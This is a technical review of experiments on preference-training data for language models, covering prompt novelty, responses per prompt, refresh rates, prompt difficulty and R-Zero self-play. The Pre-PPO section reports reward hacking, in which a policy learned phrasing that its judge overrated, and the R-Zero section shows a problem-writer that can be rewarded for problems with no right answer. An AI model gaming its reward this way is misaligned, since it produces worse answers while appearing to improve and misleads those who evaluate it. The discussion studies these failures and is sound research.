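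The quality of the chosen response can affect results much more than the quality of the rejected one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* tested both on about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu model. When the rejected response was always the worst available, improving the chosen response from low quality to the best available raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best, changing the rejected response from high quality to the worst raised the score only from 33.6% to 36.5%. The prompts were the same throughout, so the slight losses in the Tülu experiment may come from weaker pairs rather than from repeating the prompts.

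While developing two models with 16.8 billion and 290 billion parameters, Ant Group's Ling Team (2025, *Every FLOP Counts*) added new responses to its dataset by sampling from the same prompts at different temperatures. Performance fell slightly compared with the original dataset, and the team recommends using diverse, unique prompts instead. However, the paper reports no scores for this comparison, and the temperature may have caused the decline, since sampling at a higher temperature can produce worse responses.

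Neither experiment shows what happens when an updated policy answers the old prompts again. In Pang and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, that worked better than doubling the number of pairs in one round. Extra pairs made in advance can therefore add almost nothing, even when another round on the same prompts would still help.

### Prompts already seen in supervised fine-tuning

Before preference training, the Tülu model had learned to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Lambert and colleagues tested whether prompts already used in that stage are less useful for preference training. They compared DPO on 100,000 of those prompts with DPO on prompts from the same public datasets that they had left out of fine-tuning. The unused prompts gave slightly better results.

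This is a fairly clean test of novelty because both sets of prompts came from the same sources. But the model had seen the used prompts in fine-tuning, which teaches it one particular answer to each prompt, whereas a round of iterative DPO teaches it to prefer one of its answers to another. The unused prompts also had only a small advantage, and a mixture of the two did best.

New prompts weren't always worth adding. The final dataset for the 8-billion-parameter model had 271,409 pairs but left out 82,783 unused prompts from WildChat, which the team included for the 70-billion-parameter model. The team also tried synthetic prompts written from the viewpoint of invented people, or personas. Those about following precise instructions helped, but those about maths and coding didn't improve those skills and slightly lowered the average score.

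The choice of prompts had a modest effect. Across the 14 trial mixtures the team lists, the average score ranged from 60.5 to 62.3. In a separate test on 10,000 prompts, replacing GPT-4o with any of four other judges lowered the average by at most 0.7 points.

### When extra responses are worth more

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion to the Tülu team in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*. They fixed the number of responses to label at 48,000 and divided them among 24,000, 16,000 or 12,000 prompts from a public collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness.

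The experiments used two training methods other than DPO. Preference ranking optimization (PRO) learns from the whole ranking of responses to a prompt, and the other method imitates the top response. A separate reward model scored the trained models' answers.

| Average reward score | 24,000 prompts, 2 responses each | 16,000 prompts, 3 each | 12,000 prompts, 4 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, PRO | 53.78 | 54.67 | 55.30 |
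| OPT-1.3B, imitation | 52.63 | 54.18 | 55.06 |
| LLaMA-7B, PRO | 55.16 | 55.89 | 57.50 |
| LLaMA-7B, imitation | 54.63 | 55.53 | 56.13 |

Adding prompts also helped, but less than adding responses per prompt. For the smaller model with PRO, going from two to four responses for each of 12,000 prompts raised the score by 2.5 points. Doubling the number of prompts instead raised it by 1.0.

Song and colleagues argue that a small number of prompts is enough to bring out behaviour the model is already capable of, while comparing more responses gives a clearer signal. But comparison can't explain the imitation results, because imitation uses only the top response. A simpler explanation is that the best of four responses tends to be better than the best of two. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of four is 1.03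 above, and the best of 16 is 1.77 above.

This would reconcile the results with Tülu 3. Song and colleagues added candidates, which improved the top response, while Lambert and colleagues made more pairs from candidates they already had, which could not improve it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* gives the same reason why sampling more candidates helps.

The experiment has weaknesses as evidence about iterative training. The added responses came from two other models, Curie and Alpaca, so they may have raised the quality of the responses as well as the number. The reward model that ranked the training responses and the one that scored the results came from the same project and could favour the same quirks, though GPT-4 also preferred the models trained with more responses per prompt. Most iterative methods also already sample between 4 and 30 responses per prompt, and in that range each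 additional response improves the best one by less.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) observed such diminishing returns in reinforcement learning in *Does RLHF Scale?* They trained a 9-billion-parameter model with PPO, the method that DPO was designed to simplify, using 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 responses per prompt. Four responses were enough for most of the gain. Going from 4 to 16 raised the average score on five tests from 52.3% to 53.0% with a 9-billion-parameter reward model, and from 53.5% to 53.6% with a 32-billion-parameter one.

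The pairing rule may also need to change when each prompt has very many responses. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) drew 200 responses per prompt and found that pairing the best with the worst gave the lowest training loss, but less extreme pairs produced a better model. The paper suggests overfitting as a possible cause. The worst of 200 responses may be so bad that the policy can learn to reject it without learning much about what makes a good answer.

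### More prompts for the judge

Hou and colleagues found extra prompts more valuable than extra responses per prompt for training a reward model. They used 11,000 maths questions and varied either the number of questions or the number of solutions per question. For example, a dataset of 55,000 solutions could have five solutions to each of the 11,000 questions or 40 solutions to each of 1,375. They tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 4 or 64 solutions to new problems.

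At equal dataset sizes, more questions consistently worked better than more solutions per question, especially when the reward model chose from 64 solutions. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the number of questions. This makes sense because the reward model has to recognize correct solutions to unfamiliar questions, and 40 attempts at the same question probably share many of their mistakes.

The result is about the judge, not the policy, so it doesn't contradict Song and colleagues. It also suggests another use for new prompts when training stalls. If the judge can no longer separate good responses from bad ones, labelled responses to new prompts could improve it, and the policy might then learn more from its old prompts. Hou and colleagues recommend collecting as many diverse prompts as possible for the reward model, but only a moderate number of high-quality ones for the policy.

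Hou and colleagues recommend using fewer prompts to train the policy because adding more did little. They collected more than 200,000 prompts and tracked a PPO policy as it trained. Its reward kept rising, but its scores on maths and coding tests improved quickly and then levelled off. If the run used each prompt once, the scores levelled off while the policy was still seeing new prompts. Hou and colleagues suspect errors in the reward model, which would explain why the reward rose without further gains on the tests.

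### When more preference data starts to hurt

In DPO, too much data can make a model worse. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a later family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes training on pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. As the number of pairs grew, performance on each kind of task peaked and then fell, at different dataset sizes for different tasks. The team therefore tuned dataset size along with the learning rate.

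*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which introduced this way of making pairs, had already compared training sets of 100,000, 150,000, 200,000 and 264,806 pairs for an 8-billion-parameter model and similarly found that a subset was typically slightly better than the full set.

Stale prompts probably did not cause the decline, since the full Olmo preference dataset draws on about 260,000 prompts. *Olmo 3* compares the decline to the known need for early stopping in preference training. In a single pass, more pairs mean more updates against the same reference model, and the policy may keep exaggerating differences it has already learned. For example, the larger model's responses tended to be longer, so the team limited the length difference for conversational prompts.

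More prompts on a subject didn't reliably improve scores on it either. When the Olmo team increased the share of coding prompts, coding scores fell. They suggest that the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses matters more than the subject of the prompt. They had also tried to update an older dataset by using better models to write the responses, but this failed at first, apparently because even the rejected responses were too good. They fixed this by adding weaker models and always rejecting the worst response.

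Selection can matter more than size. *When Data is the Algorithm* combined five public datasets, including Tülu's, and removed pairs with poor prompts or with labels that conflicted with a separate reward model's scores. The resulting set had 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than Tülu's. It raised the average score from 53.96% to 56.04% for a Llama model and from 59.56% to 62.05% for a Qwen model, and also did better on six other models.

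But a larger dataset still helped once the data was clean. The Llama model scored 54.16% with a first version of 170,000 pairs. Adding 17,000 maths and coding pairs raised the score to 55.36%, and another 3,000 pairs on information-seeking and reasoning raised it to 56.04%. The last 3,000 pairs were chosen to fill a gap, so they don't show what 3,000 arbitrary new prompts would do.

### Three ways to spend 60,000 prompts

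Round size is easy to confuse with gradient batch size, the number of examples used in each weight update. In Hou and colleagues' PPO runs, the policy answered 1,024 prompts and then trained on the answers in eight updates, each using responses to 128 prompts, so the round size was 1,024 prompts and the batch size was 128 prompts. Doubling the batch size would halve the number of updates, but the policy would still answer 1,024 prompts before training.

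Suppose an experimenter can make 60,000 preference pairs and trains on them in batches of 100, for a total of 600 updates. With one pair per prompt in each round, the pairs could come from one round of 60,000 prompts, three rounds of 20,000 new prompts each, or three rounds on the same 20,000 prompts. They could also come from one round of 20,000 prompts with three pairs per prompt.

| Schedule | Different prompts | Total pairs | Updates | Greatest age of a response, in updates |
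|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 600 | 599 |
| Three rounds, 20,000 new prompts each | 60,000 | 60,000 | 600 | 199 |
| Three rounds, same 20,000 prompts | 20,000 | 60,000 | 600 | 199 |
| One round of 20,000, three pairs per prompt | 20,000 | 60,000 | 600 | 599 |

The last column shows how many updates the policy has had since it generated the oldest response still in use. The case for splitting a large set of prompts, as PFPO did, is that during one very large round the policy drifts away from the responses it sampled at the start. By the end, it may be training to avoid mistakes it no longer makes, while its new mistakes are missing from the data.

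The DPO loss adds another reason, since a pair has less effect on the weights once the policy clearly favours the chosen response. If early training teaches the policy a general preference, later pairs may lose much of their effect before they are used. Starting a new round with the current policy as the reference restores that effect, so it can speed up learning even on old prompts.

Comparing three rounds that each use new prompts with three rounds that reuse the same 20,000 would isolate the effect of new prompts. PFPO, which used a different model for each schedule, lacks this control, and no published DPO experiment seems to include it.

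Ye and colleagues' runs with human prompts come close to comparing one large round with several small ones, but they show no consistent effect of round size. One round on about 60,000 prompts did far better than three rounds of 20,000 (the run with the odd decline), but slightly worse than three rounds of 10,000.

**Repeated prompts with new or old responses.** Pang and colleagues' GSM8K experiment is a smaller version of the comparison between the last two rows, with two rounds instead of three. New responses from the updated policy did better than old ones.

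The Tülu 3 experiments address the difference between the first and last rows, and their results favour more prompts within one round. However, the experiments expanded two different datasets separately and didn't compare them at the same number of pairs.

### How often the policy should write new responses

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO and varied how often the model that writes the responses received the latest weights: after every update (online DPO), after every 5, 10 or 100 updates (semi-online), or never (offline).

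For maths, they used about 260,000 problems from NuminaMath with known answers. For open-ended instructions, they used WildChat prompts and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The AlpacaEval 2 scores below are length-controlled.

| Score, % | Before | Never | Every 100 updates | Every 10 | Every 5 | Every update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 47.4 | 53.7 | 58.9 | 57.2 | – | 58.7 |
| NuminaMath test | 33.9 | 36.4 | 39.3 | 39.4 | – | 39.6 |
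| AlpacaEval 2 | 27.3 | 53.2 | – | 81.6 | 78.7 | 83.1 |

Some refreshing helped, adding about 5 points on Math500, 3 on the NuminaMath test and more than 25 on AlpacaEval. But refreshing more often than every 100 updates made little difference in maths. Infrequent refreshing is also more efficient, because many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for each update.

With 100 pairs per update, as in the example, refreshing every 100 updates would mean rounds of 10,000 pairs. The three-round schedules refresh every 200 updates, which falls between the longest interval tested and never refreshing. Rounds of 20,000 pairs may be small enough to get the full benefit, but this experiment can't confirm that. These sizes are also in usable pairs, not prompts. Lanchantin and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that about half the NuminaMath samples in each batch yielded no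 pair because the model's answers were all right or all wrong. At that rate, 10,000 pairs would require about 20,000 prompts.

The instruction-following result is especially relevant to stale prompts because those runs used only 1,000 prompts for 1,500 updates. At any normal batch size, each prompt would have come up many times. The AlpacaEval score still rose from 27.3% to 83.1% when the policy kept writing new responses. A larger set of prompts might have done better, but for this model, reusing a small set did not prevent a large gain.

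The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the responses' age. In some configurations, the reference model was updated at the same time as the model writing the responses, which could also improve results. The reported errors come from sampling repeatedly from the trained models, not from repeating the training, so small differences between refresh intervals could be due to chance in training.

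Other evidence also suggests that responses from the current policy are valuable. Lambert and colleagues found that including the Tülu model's own responses improved the average score over using only other models' responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports that including a 10% share of the policy's own responses, used as rejected responses, raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain.

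Comparisons of online and offline training can also confound the effect of fresh responses with that of new prompts. In *Humanline* (2025), online DPO discarded about 18% of its pairs because their rewards were too close, so the experiment used 22% more prompts to match the amount of offline data ($1/(1-0.18) \approx 1.22$). *Humanline* acknowledges that the greater variety of prompts may have given online training an extra advantage. Using the same prompts for both and accepting fewer online pairs would remove that advantage, but the online policy would then train on less data. Running both versions would show how much each choice affects the results.

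## Whether harder prompts help: two experiments with opposite results

If a policy stalls because it has mastered its prompts, harder prompts should give it more to learn. Two teams tested this and reached opposite conclusions. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that models of 7 and 8 billion parameters learned more from easy prompts. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that much larger models did better when the team added only the new prompts on which the models' responses scored lowest. But the teams defined difficulty differently and used different judges and training methods, so the results conflict less than they seem.

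### One round of DPO on hard and easy prompts

Xiao and colleagues measured a prompt's difficulty by the mean reward of the policy's own responses to it:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x, y_i).$$

The team sampled ten responses to each of about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and classed prompts with a low mean reward as hard.

The measure does seem to track difficulty. When GPT-4o rated the difficulty of 800 of these prompts, its ratings matched their mean-reward quarter more than 85% of the time. A second reward model produced a similar ranking, with a correlation of 0.72. The two reward models' hardest quarters, each about 15,000 prompts, shared more than 9,400 prompts, compared with about 3,800 expected by chance. However, two reward models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that either judges hard prompts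 well.

The team then trained each policy for one round of DPO on the hardest quarter of the prompts, using the best and worst of five responses as the pair. For comparison, they drew three random samples of the same size from the other three quarters.

| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate, % (raw win rate in brackets) | Before | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
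| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1 (10.9) | 24.2 (18.8) | 29.5 (32.1) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6 (14.7) | 26.0 (23.1) | 28.6 (28.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8 (24.2) | 34.3 (38.3) | 34.8 (38.7) |

The hard prompts improved all three models, but they improved Tülu and Mistral less than the easier prompts did. The three Tülu runs on easier prompts ranged from 28.2% to 30.8%, so the 5.3-point gap is probably not due to chance. However, the team ran the hard quarter only once per model. When they trained a model on each quarter of the prompts separately, results improved steadily from the hardest quarter to the easiest.

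For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap nearly disappeared. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the model's greater capacity, but size can't be the reason, because Tülu is built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base. The models differ in their later training. This version of Tülu had only been trained to imitate example answers, while Meta had already put the Instruct model through several rounds of preference training.

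Easy prompts may therefore teach a general style of helpful answer that Tülu still lacked. Tülu's average response grew from 1,115 to 2,112 characters after training on easier prompts, but only to 1,502 after training on hard ones. If so, easy prompts would lose much of their advantage once a model has learned that style.

### Dropping hard prompts, reordering them and improving their answers

Removing the hardest quarter of the full training set slightly raised the scores of both Tülu and Mistral. Keeping only the easiest 30% raised them further.

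| Score, % | All prompts | Random 30% | Easiest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 34.4 | 33.5 | 38.9 |
| Tülu, Arena-Hard | 38.8 | 34.1 | 40.1 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 29.2 | 27.9 | 31.4 |
| Mistral, Arena-Hard | 21.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

The random 30% did worse than the full set, so a smaller training set doesn't explain the gain. But part of the AlpacaEval lead may be luck, because the team tried several shares between 10% and 50% and chose the best by its AlpacaEval score. On Arena-Hard, the gains over the full set were only 1.3 and 1.9 points, which is within the noise of a 500-request test. Repeating the Tülu experiment with two other reward models gave better evidence, as the easiest 30% again beat the full set on AlpacaEval, by 3.1 and 2.5 points.

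Some prompts that count as hard by this measure may simply be bad. Yu and colleagues, who developed the RIP filter, tried a similar rule on WildChat and found that dropping the half of prompts with the lowest average reward improved their validation score. Filtering by the reward of the worst response worked better. That filter also cut the share of prompts that GPT-4 Turbo rated poor from 31.6% to 7.9%, and the share that GPT-4 declined to answer on safety grounds from 12.3% to 0.04%.

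So a low reward can mean that a prompt is hard, that it is unclear or that the policy should refuse it. Xiao and colleagues don't separate these cases, although UltraFeedback is cleaner than WildChat. The distinction matters because a stronger model may be able to learn from a hard prompt but not from a nonsensical one. The full RIP filter still helped a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 82.9 on Arena-Hard after training on filtered prompts and 70.5 after training on unfiltered ones.

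Ordering prompts from easy to hard is an obvious alternative to discarding the hard ones. When Xiao and colleagues tried this on Tülu, it scored 33.8%, compared with 34.4% for the same prompts in random order.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, using a measure of difficulty that applies to whole preference pairs. They trained models with DPO on half of the data, then computed those models' DPO loss on each pair in the other half. They treated pairs with a high loss as difficult. Training on only the easiest half of the pairs raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 15.1% to 27.1% for a Mistral 7B model and from 18.2% to 24.9% for a Llama 3 8B model. Easy pairs in random order worked about as well as pairs sorted from easy to hard, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult ones.

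In both experiments, all the responses existed before training began, so the responses to the hard prompts were out of date by the time the policy trained on them. Moving from easy to hard prompts over several rounds, with new responses generated in each round, would test ordering more fairly.

Better chosen responses didn't solve the problem either. Xiao and colleagues replaced the chosen responses to the hardest prompts with the best of 20 samples, which gave 33.6% and 33.2% in two versions of the experiment. Taking the chosen responses from Llama-3-70B gave 34.4% and 26.1%. The team concludes that the cause is the policy's limited capacity, not poor chosen responses.

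The reward model could still be the cause. If it can't rank answers to hard prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of 20 samples instead of 5 only creates more chances for it to overrate a bad answer. The larger model's responses partly avoid this problem but introduce another, because they are less like what the policy would write.

Gao and colleagues tested for wrong labels more directly by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the most difficult 40% of pairs. This didn't prevent the decline, and they infer that label noise isn't the main cause. But swapping helps only if most of the labels are wrong. If the judge were guessing, about half the labels would be wrong both before and after the swap. So the test makes systematic mislabelling unlikely, but the labels on difficult pairs could still be close to random.

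### Pre-PPO: keeping the prompts with the lowest scores

Shen and colleagues (a different team from the one that wrote *AIPO*) trained two ByteDance models, of about 25 and 150 billion parameters, with PPO. The main judge was a language model that compared each response with a reference answer and scored it from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct answer. For other tasks, it was the best of several responses that the model being trained had written before reinforcement learning. For some tasks, the team also used verifiers, such as one that ran code against tests.

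They first enlarged the prompt pool from one million to six million. The smaller model's overall test score was 37.7 with either pool. With the larger pool, the score peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which should have meant that they were better than the reference answers. When the team read them, they found that many were worse. The policy had learned turns of phrase that the judge overrated, a failure known as reward hacking. The hacking was more common and more severe in responses with higher scores.

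The team's remedy, Pre-PPO, selects the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts and adds them to the original million. It ranks prompts within each subject because typical scores vary between subjects. About 90% of prompts scored above 0.5, so the selected 10% are roughly those on which the policy hadn't yet matched the reference.

Shen and colleagues don't make clear which version of the policy wrote the scored responses. It was probably one that had already been through PPO, because a policy that hadn't would rarely beat the best of its own samples. If so, their hard prompts are ones the policy still hasn't learned after training, whereas Xiao and colleagues' hard prompts are ones the policy answers badly before preference training.

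Pre-PPO alone raised the larger model's score on a difficult test set from 34.0 to 35.1. Adding training on coding and maths before other subjects raised it to 35.4. Human evaluators gave the model trained with both changes 67.6, compared with 64.4 for the one trained on the original prompts.

The training curves are more relevant to stalling. With the smaller model, Pre-PPO did about as well as training on the original prompts for the first 2,000 steps, then kept improving until step 4,000 while the original run levelled off. Changing the prompts therefore seems to have delayed a plateau, although this happened within a single long PPO run, not over rounds of DPO.

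Novelty alone can't explain the gain, because using all five million new prompts, including the selected ones, brought no improvement. Keeping 20% or 50% of them instead of 10% also made results worse. But the team didn't train on a random 10% of the new prompts for comparison, as Xiao and colleagues did with a random 30%, so some of the benefit could come from adding fewer prompts rather than harder ones.

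### Reward hacking and lost variety

How long the policy kept improving depended on how its responses were judged. On tasks with a verifier, scores rose throughout training. On tasks where the judge was given a correct answer, they rose until about step 2,800. On tasks where the judge was given only the model's own best response, they rose until about step 2,100 and then fell. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled because the kinds of task differ, but the order is what one would expect if the least reliable judge failed first.

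Shen and colleagues also blame lost variety. The entropy of the policy's responses, a measure of how unpredictable they are, fell steadily during PPO. To find out why, the team sampled five responses to each prompt and measured how many edits it takes to turn one into another. On creative writing, which has no correct answer, the judge separated very different responses well but barely distinguished similar ones. The team hypothesizes that the policy quickly learns these coarse differences and loses variety, which then makes finer distinctions harder to learn.

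Their own results only partly support this. With the combined method, responses to creative tasks stayed more varied than with ordinary training, but responses in maths and coding became less varied. Some of the largest gains were in maths and coding, so variety can't be the whole explanation.

A follow-up experiment suggests that difficulty matters less than it seemed. Pre-PPO had excluded many maths and logic prompts because of their high scores. When the team put them back, overall performance improved slightly, so easy problems with known answers were not doing harm. Most of the benefit seems to come from removing creative prompts on which the policy could exploit the judge, so Pre-PPO may help more by reducing reward hacking than by finding harder prompts.

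### Three measures of difficulty and one prompt

Suppose the prompt is "In how many ways can eight people sit round a table if two of them refuse to sit together?" The answer is 3,600. Of ten responses, five give that answer and five give 4,320, which ignores that the two people can sit in either order. A reward model that can't do the counting scores all ten between 0.21 and 0.25. Their average is 0.23, compared with 0.60 for a typical prompt.

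| Measure | Value | Selection rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.23, far below average | Keep the easiest 30% | Drop the prompt |
| Reward gap | 0.04, very small | Favour large gaps, as in eva | Rarely choose it |
| Pass rate | 0.5 | Favour problems with mixed results | Keep it |

This prompt is one of the hardest by mean reward and close to ideal by pass rate, but judging by reward gap, the policy has little to learn from it, as with a trivial question.

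Which measure is right depends on whether a verifier or a reward model labels the responses. A verifier would always pair a correct answer with a wrong one. If the reward model's small score differences are random, the highest-scoring response is right and the lowest-scoring one is wrong only 28% of the time ($\frac{5}{10} \times \frac{5}{9}$). The reverse is equally likely, and in the other 44% of cases both are right or both are wrong. Dropping the prompt is therefore sensible with this reward model but would be wasteful with a verifier.

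Whether a rule should favor prompts with large or small reward gaps may also depend on the data, as the contrast between eva and RIP suggests. Yu and colleagues found that training on the half of the WildChat prompts with the smallest reward gaps gave a better model than training on the full set, and training on the half with the largest gaps gave a worse one.

Measures based on DPO's implicit reward conflict just as sharply. Gao and colleagues keep low-loss pairs, where the trained models clearly favour the chosen response and the implicit reward gap is therefore large. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, instead keep pairs with a small gap, arguing that these are harder and more informative. The two methods measure the gap differently, since Gao and colleagues use only models that haven't trained on the pair, but one method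 would still discard many of the pairs that the other ranks highest.

### Model strength, the judge and the algorithm

Stronger policies seem to cope better with difficult data. Gao and colleagues estimated that the best share of pairs to keep was 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Shen and colleagues' models were several times larger than Xiao and colleagues', which may partly explain the opposite results.

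But small models can benefit from hard prompts. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) used GRPO with exact answer checking to train models on different tenths of GSM8K, chosen by pass rate or at random. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, smaller than any that Xiao and colleagues used, gained 34.2 points from the hardest tenth, 29.5 from a random tenth and 3.5 from the easiest.

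The difference came from how often the problems produced both right and wrong solutions, as the usable-prompt calculation would predict. The easiest problems did so in about 4% of training steps and the hardest in 34%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that started out much weaker on this test gained almost as much from the easiest tenth (36.5 points) as from the hardest (40.3), because even the easy problems gave it mixed results more often.

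Even the hardest tenth of GSM8K is largely within reach of these models. Pikus and colleagues also report better results on the much harder AIME 2025 competition, but the improvement is one question out of 15.

Differences between the algorithms could matter too. PPO and GRPO keep generating new responses, so a prompt that the policy can't solve at first may become useful later. A single round of DPO uses only the policy's initial attempts. PPO runs are also often longer, so the policy has more time to exhaust the easy prompts and exploit the judge. Xiao and colleagues expect their conclusions to extend to other preference optimization methods but tested only DPO.

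Easy prompts aren't always better for DPO, however. In *Dynamic Sampling that Adapts*, Rao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with eight rounds of DPO on maths problems. The policy tried each problem eight times, and the team removed the problems it always or never solved. They then trained on the hardest 70% of the rest. This raised the average score on eight tests by 0.8 to 1.8 points compared with eight rounds on randomly drawn problems.

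More than half of that improvement came from two competition tests with only 70 questions between them. The method also favoured topics where the policy made the most mistakes, so difficulty wasn't the only thing that changed. Still, small models did better when trained with DPO on harder problems, as long as the problems were solvable and a program could check the answers.

The judge therefore explains the pattern better than model size or the algorithm. Hard prompts helped where answers could be checked, and removing low-reward prompts helped where a reward model had to rank open-ended responses. Xiao and colleagues removed prompts whose responses received low scores from the reward model, which may have ranked them poorly, while Shen and colleagues removed prompts whose responses their judge scored too high. Both filters could work by reducing the judge's errors, but neither team measured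 how often its judge was wrong at each level of difficulty.

The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments used different tests. AlpacaEval consists mostly of ordinary requests, so a generally helpful style raises scores a lot. Shen and colleagues' tests put much more weight on reasoning, maths and coding. Easy prompts could be better training for AlpacaEval, and hard prompts could be better for Shen and colleagues' tests.

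### After several rounds

Xiao and colleagues trained each model for one round, and none of their policies had stalled. Even Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training, gained more than 10 points from either set of prompts. Their results show which prompts are best for a policy that can still improve easily.

After three rounds on the easiest 30%, the ranking could reverse, because those prompts may stop helping and some harder ones may start to. The near-equal results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct support this possibility. But if hard prompts don't help because the reward model can't rank their responses, more rounds won't make them more useful, and could make them less useful as the responses become more alike.

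Rao and colleagues come closest to testing whether new prompts restart a stalled policy, because they remeasured difficulty every round and found an advantage for harder problems after eight rounds. But they compared two complete training runs rather than switching a stalled policy from one set of prompts to the other. They also used an answer checker, which avoids the main suspected weakness of hard prompts in open-ended training.

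To settle this, an experimenter could run the plateau comparison proposed earlier on easy and hard maths problems, labelling the same responses once with the reward model and once with a verifier. If hard problems helped only with the verifier's labels, the stalled policy would need more accurate labels before it could benefit from harder prompts.

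## New problems in every round and still a plateau: R-Zero and its successors

An experimenter can also train the model that writes the problems, so that they get harder as the policy improves. Eva did not train its creator, a language model that followed rewriting templates. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a creator and a solver in turn, starting from two copies of the same base model and no problems. In every round, the creator writes new maths problems aimed at the limit of what the solver can do. A 4-billion-parameter solver improved for three rounds and then got worse, although it should have kept improving if policies stall because their prompts are old or too easy.

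R-Zero uses reinforcement learning (GRPO), so its results apply to iterative DPO only by analogy. As in DPO, the solver learns nothing from a problem whose solutions all earn the same reward. R-Zero's rounds are short, though, with 5 training steps for the creator and 15 for the solver.

### How R-Zero rewards its creator

The solver writes ten solutions to each problem $x$, and the most common final answer becomes the label, as in PFPO. Let $\hat p$ be the share of the ten solutions that give this answer. The creator's reward is

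$$r(x) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \text{rep}(x)\right).$$

Without the last term, a problem scores $1 - 2 \times 0 = 1$, the maximum, when half the solutions agree. It scores $1 - 2 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ when nine of the ten agree and 0 when all ten agree.

The term $\text{rep}(x)$ penalizes repetition. R-Zero groups the problems in a batch by how much wording they share, and each problem's penalty is its group's share of the batch. If 20 problems in a batch of 100 are alike, each loses 0.2.

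After training, the creator writes 8,000 problems, and the team keeps those on which three to seven of the ten solutions agree. The solver then trains on them, with a reward of 1 for each solution that matches the label and 0 otherwise.

Huang and colleagues justify the reward with a result that, under right-or-wrong feedback, the potential to learn has a lower bound proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. But $p$ in that result is the solver's chance of being correct, while $\hat p$ only measures agreement. Suppose the creator asks for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on how the chord is picked, which the question doesn't specify. If five solutions give 1/3, four give 1/2 and one gives 1/4, the creator earns the full reward for a problem with no right answer.

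Still, training the creator helped. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 solver averaged 45.0% on seven maths tests after training on problems from an untrained creator, and 49.9% with R-Zero (49.1% in the paper's other analyses). The 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 52.1% with the untrained creator and 53.7% with R-Zero.

### Three rounds of progress, mostly in the first

| Average on seven maths tests, % | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
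|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| Correct labels, 4 billion | – | 71.0 | 56.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 |

The 4-billion-parameter model gained 5.5 points in the first round and only 1.0 over the next two, then lost 2.6 in the fourth. Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models decline later. The two smaller models fell a round earlier, but three models are weak evidence for a trend, and the mid-sized one partly recovered in round four.

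The problems became harder from the first round to the third, as the creator's reward encouraged. On a sample of 200 problems from each round, the first-round solver answered 59% of the first round's problems correctly but only 47% of the third round's, judged against GPT-4o's answers.

Wrong labels are an obvious possible cause of the plateau. The reward favours problems that split the solver's votes, which are also the problems where the majority answer is least reliable. When Gemini checked the labels, the share it found correct fell from 71.0% to 42.2% (last row of the table). In a different sample checked by GPT-4o, the share fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds.

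Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the decline, because it didn't begin at any particular error rate. The smallest model began to get worse after a round with 70.6% correct labels, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving with 48.8%. The researchers suspect model collapse, in which a model trained on its own output loses variety and exaggerates its biases.

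Despite that argument, label errors may still contribute to the plateau. A larger model may tolerate more errors, and the 4-billion-parameter model made most of its progress in the round with the best labels. Training on the same problems with correct answers would show how much the errors matter.

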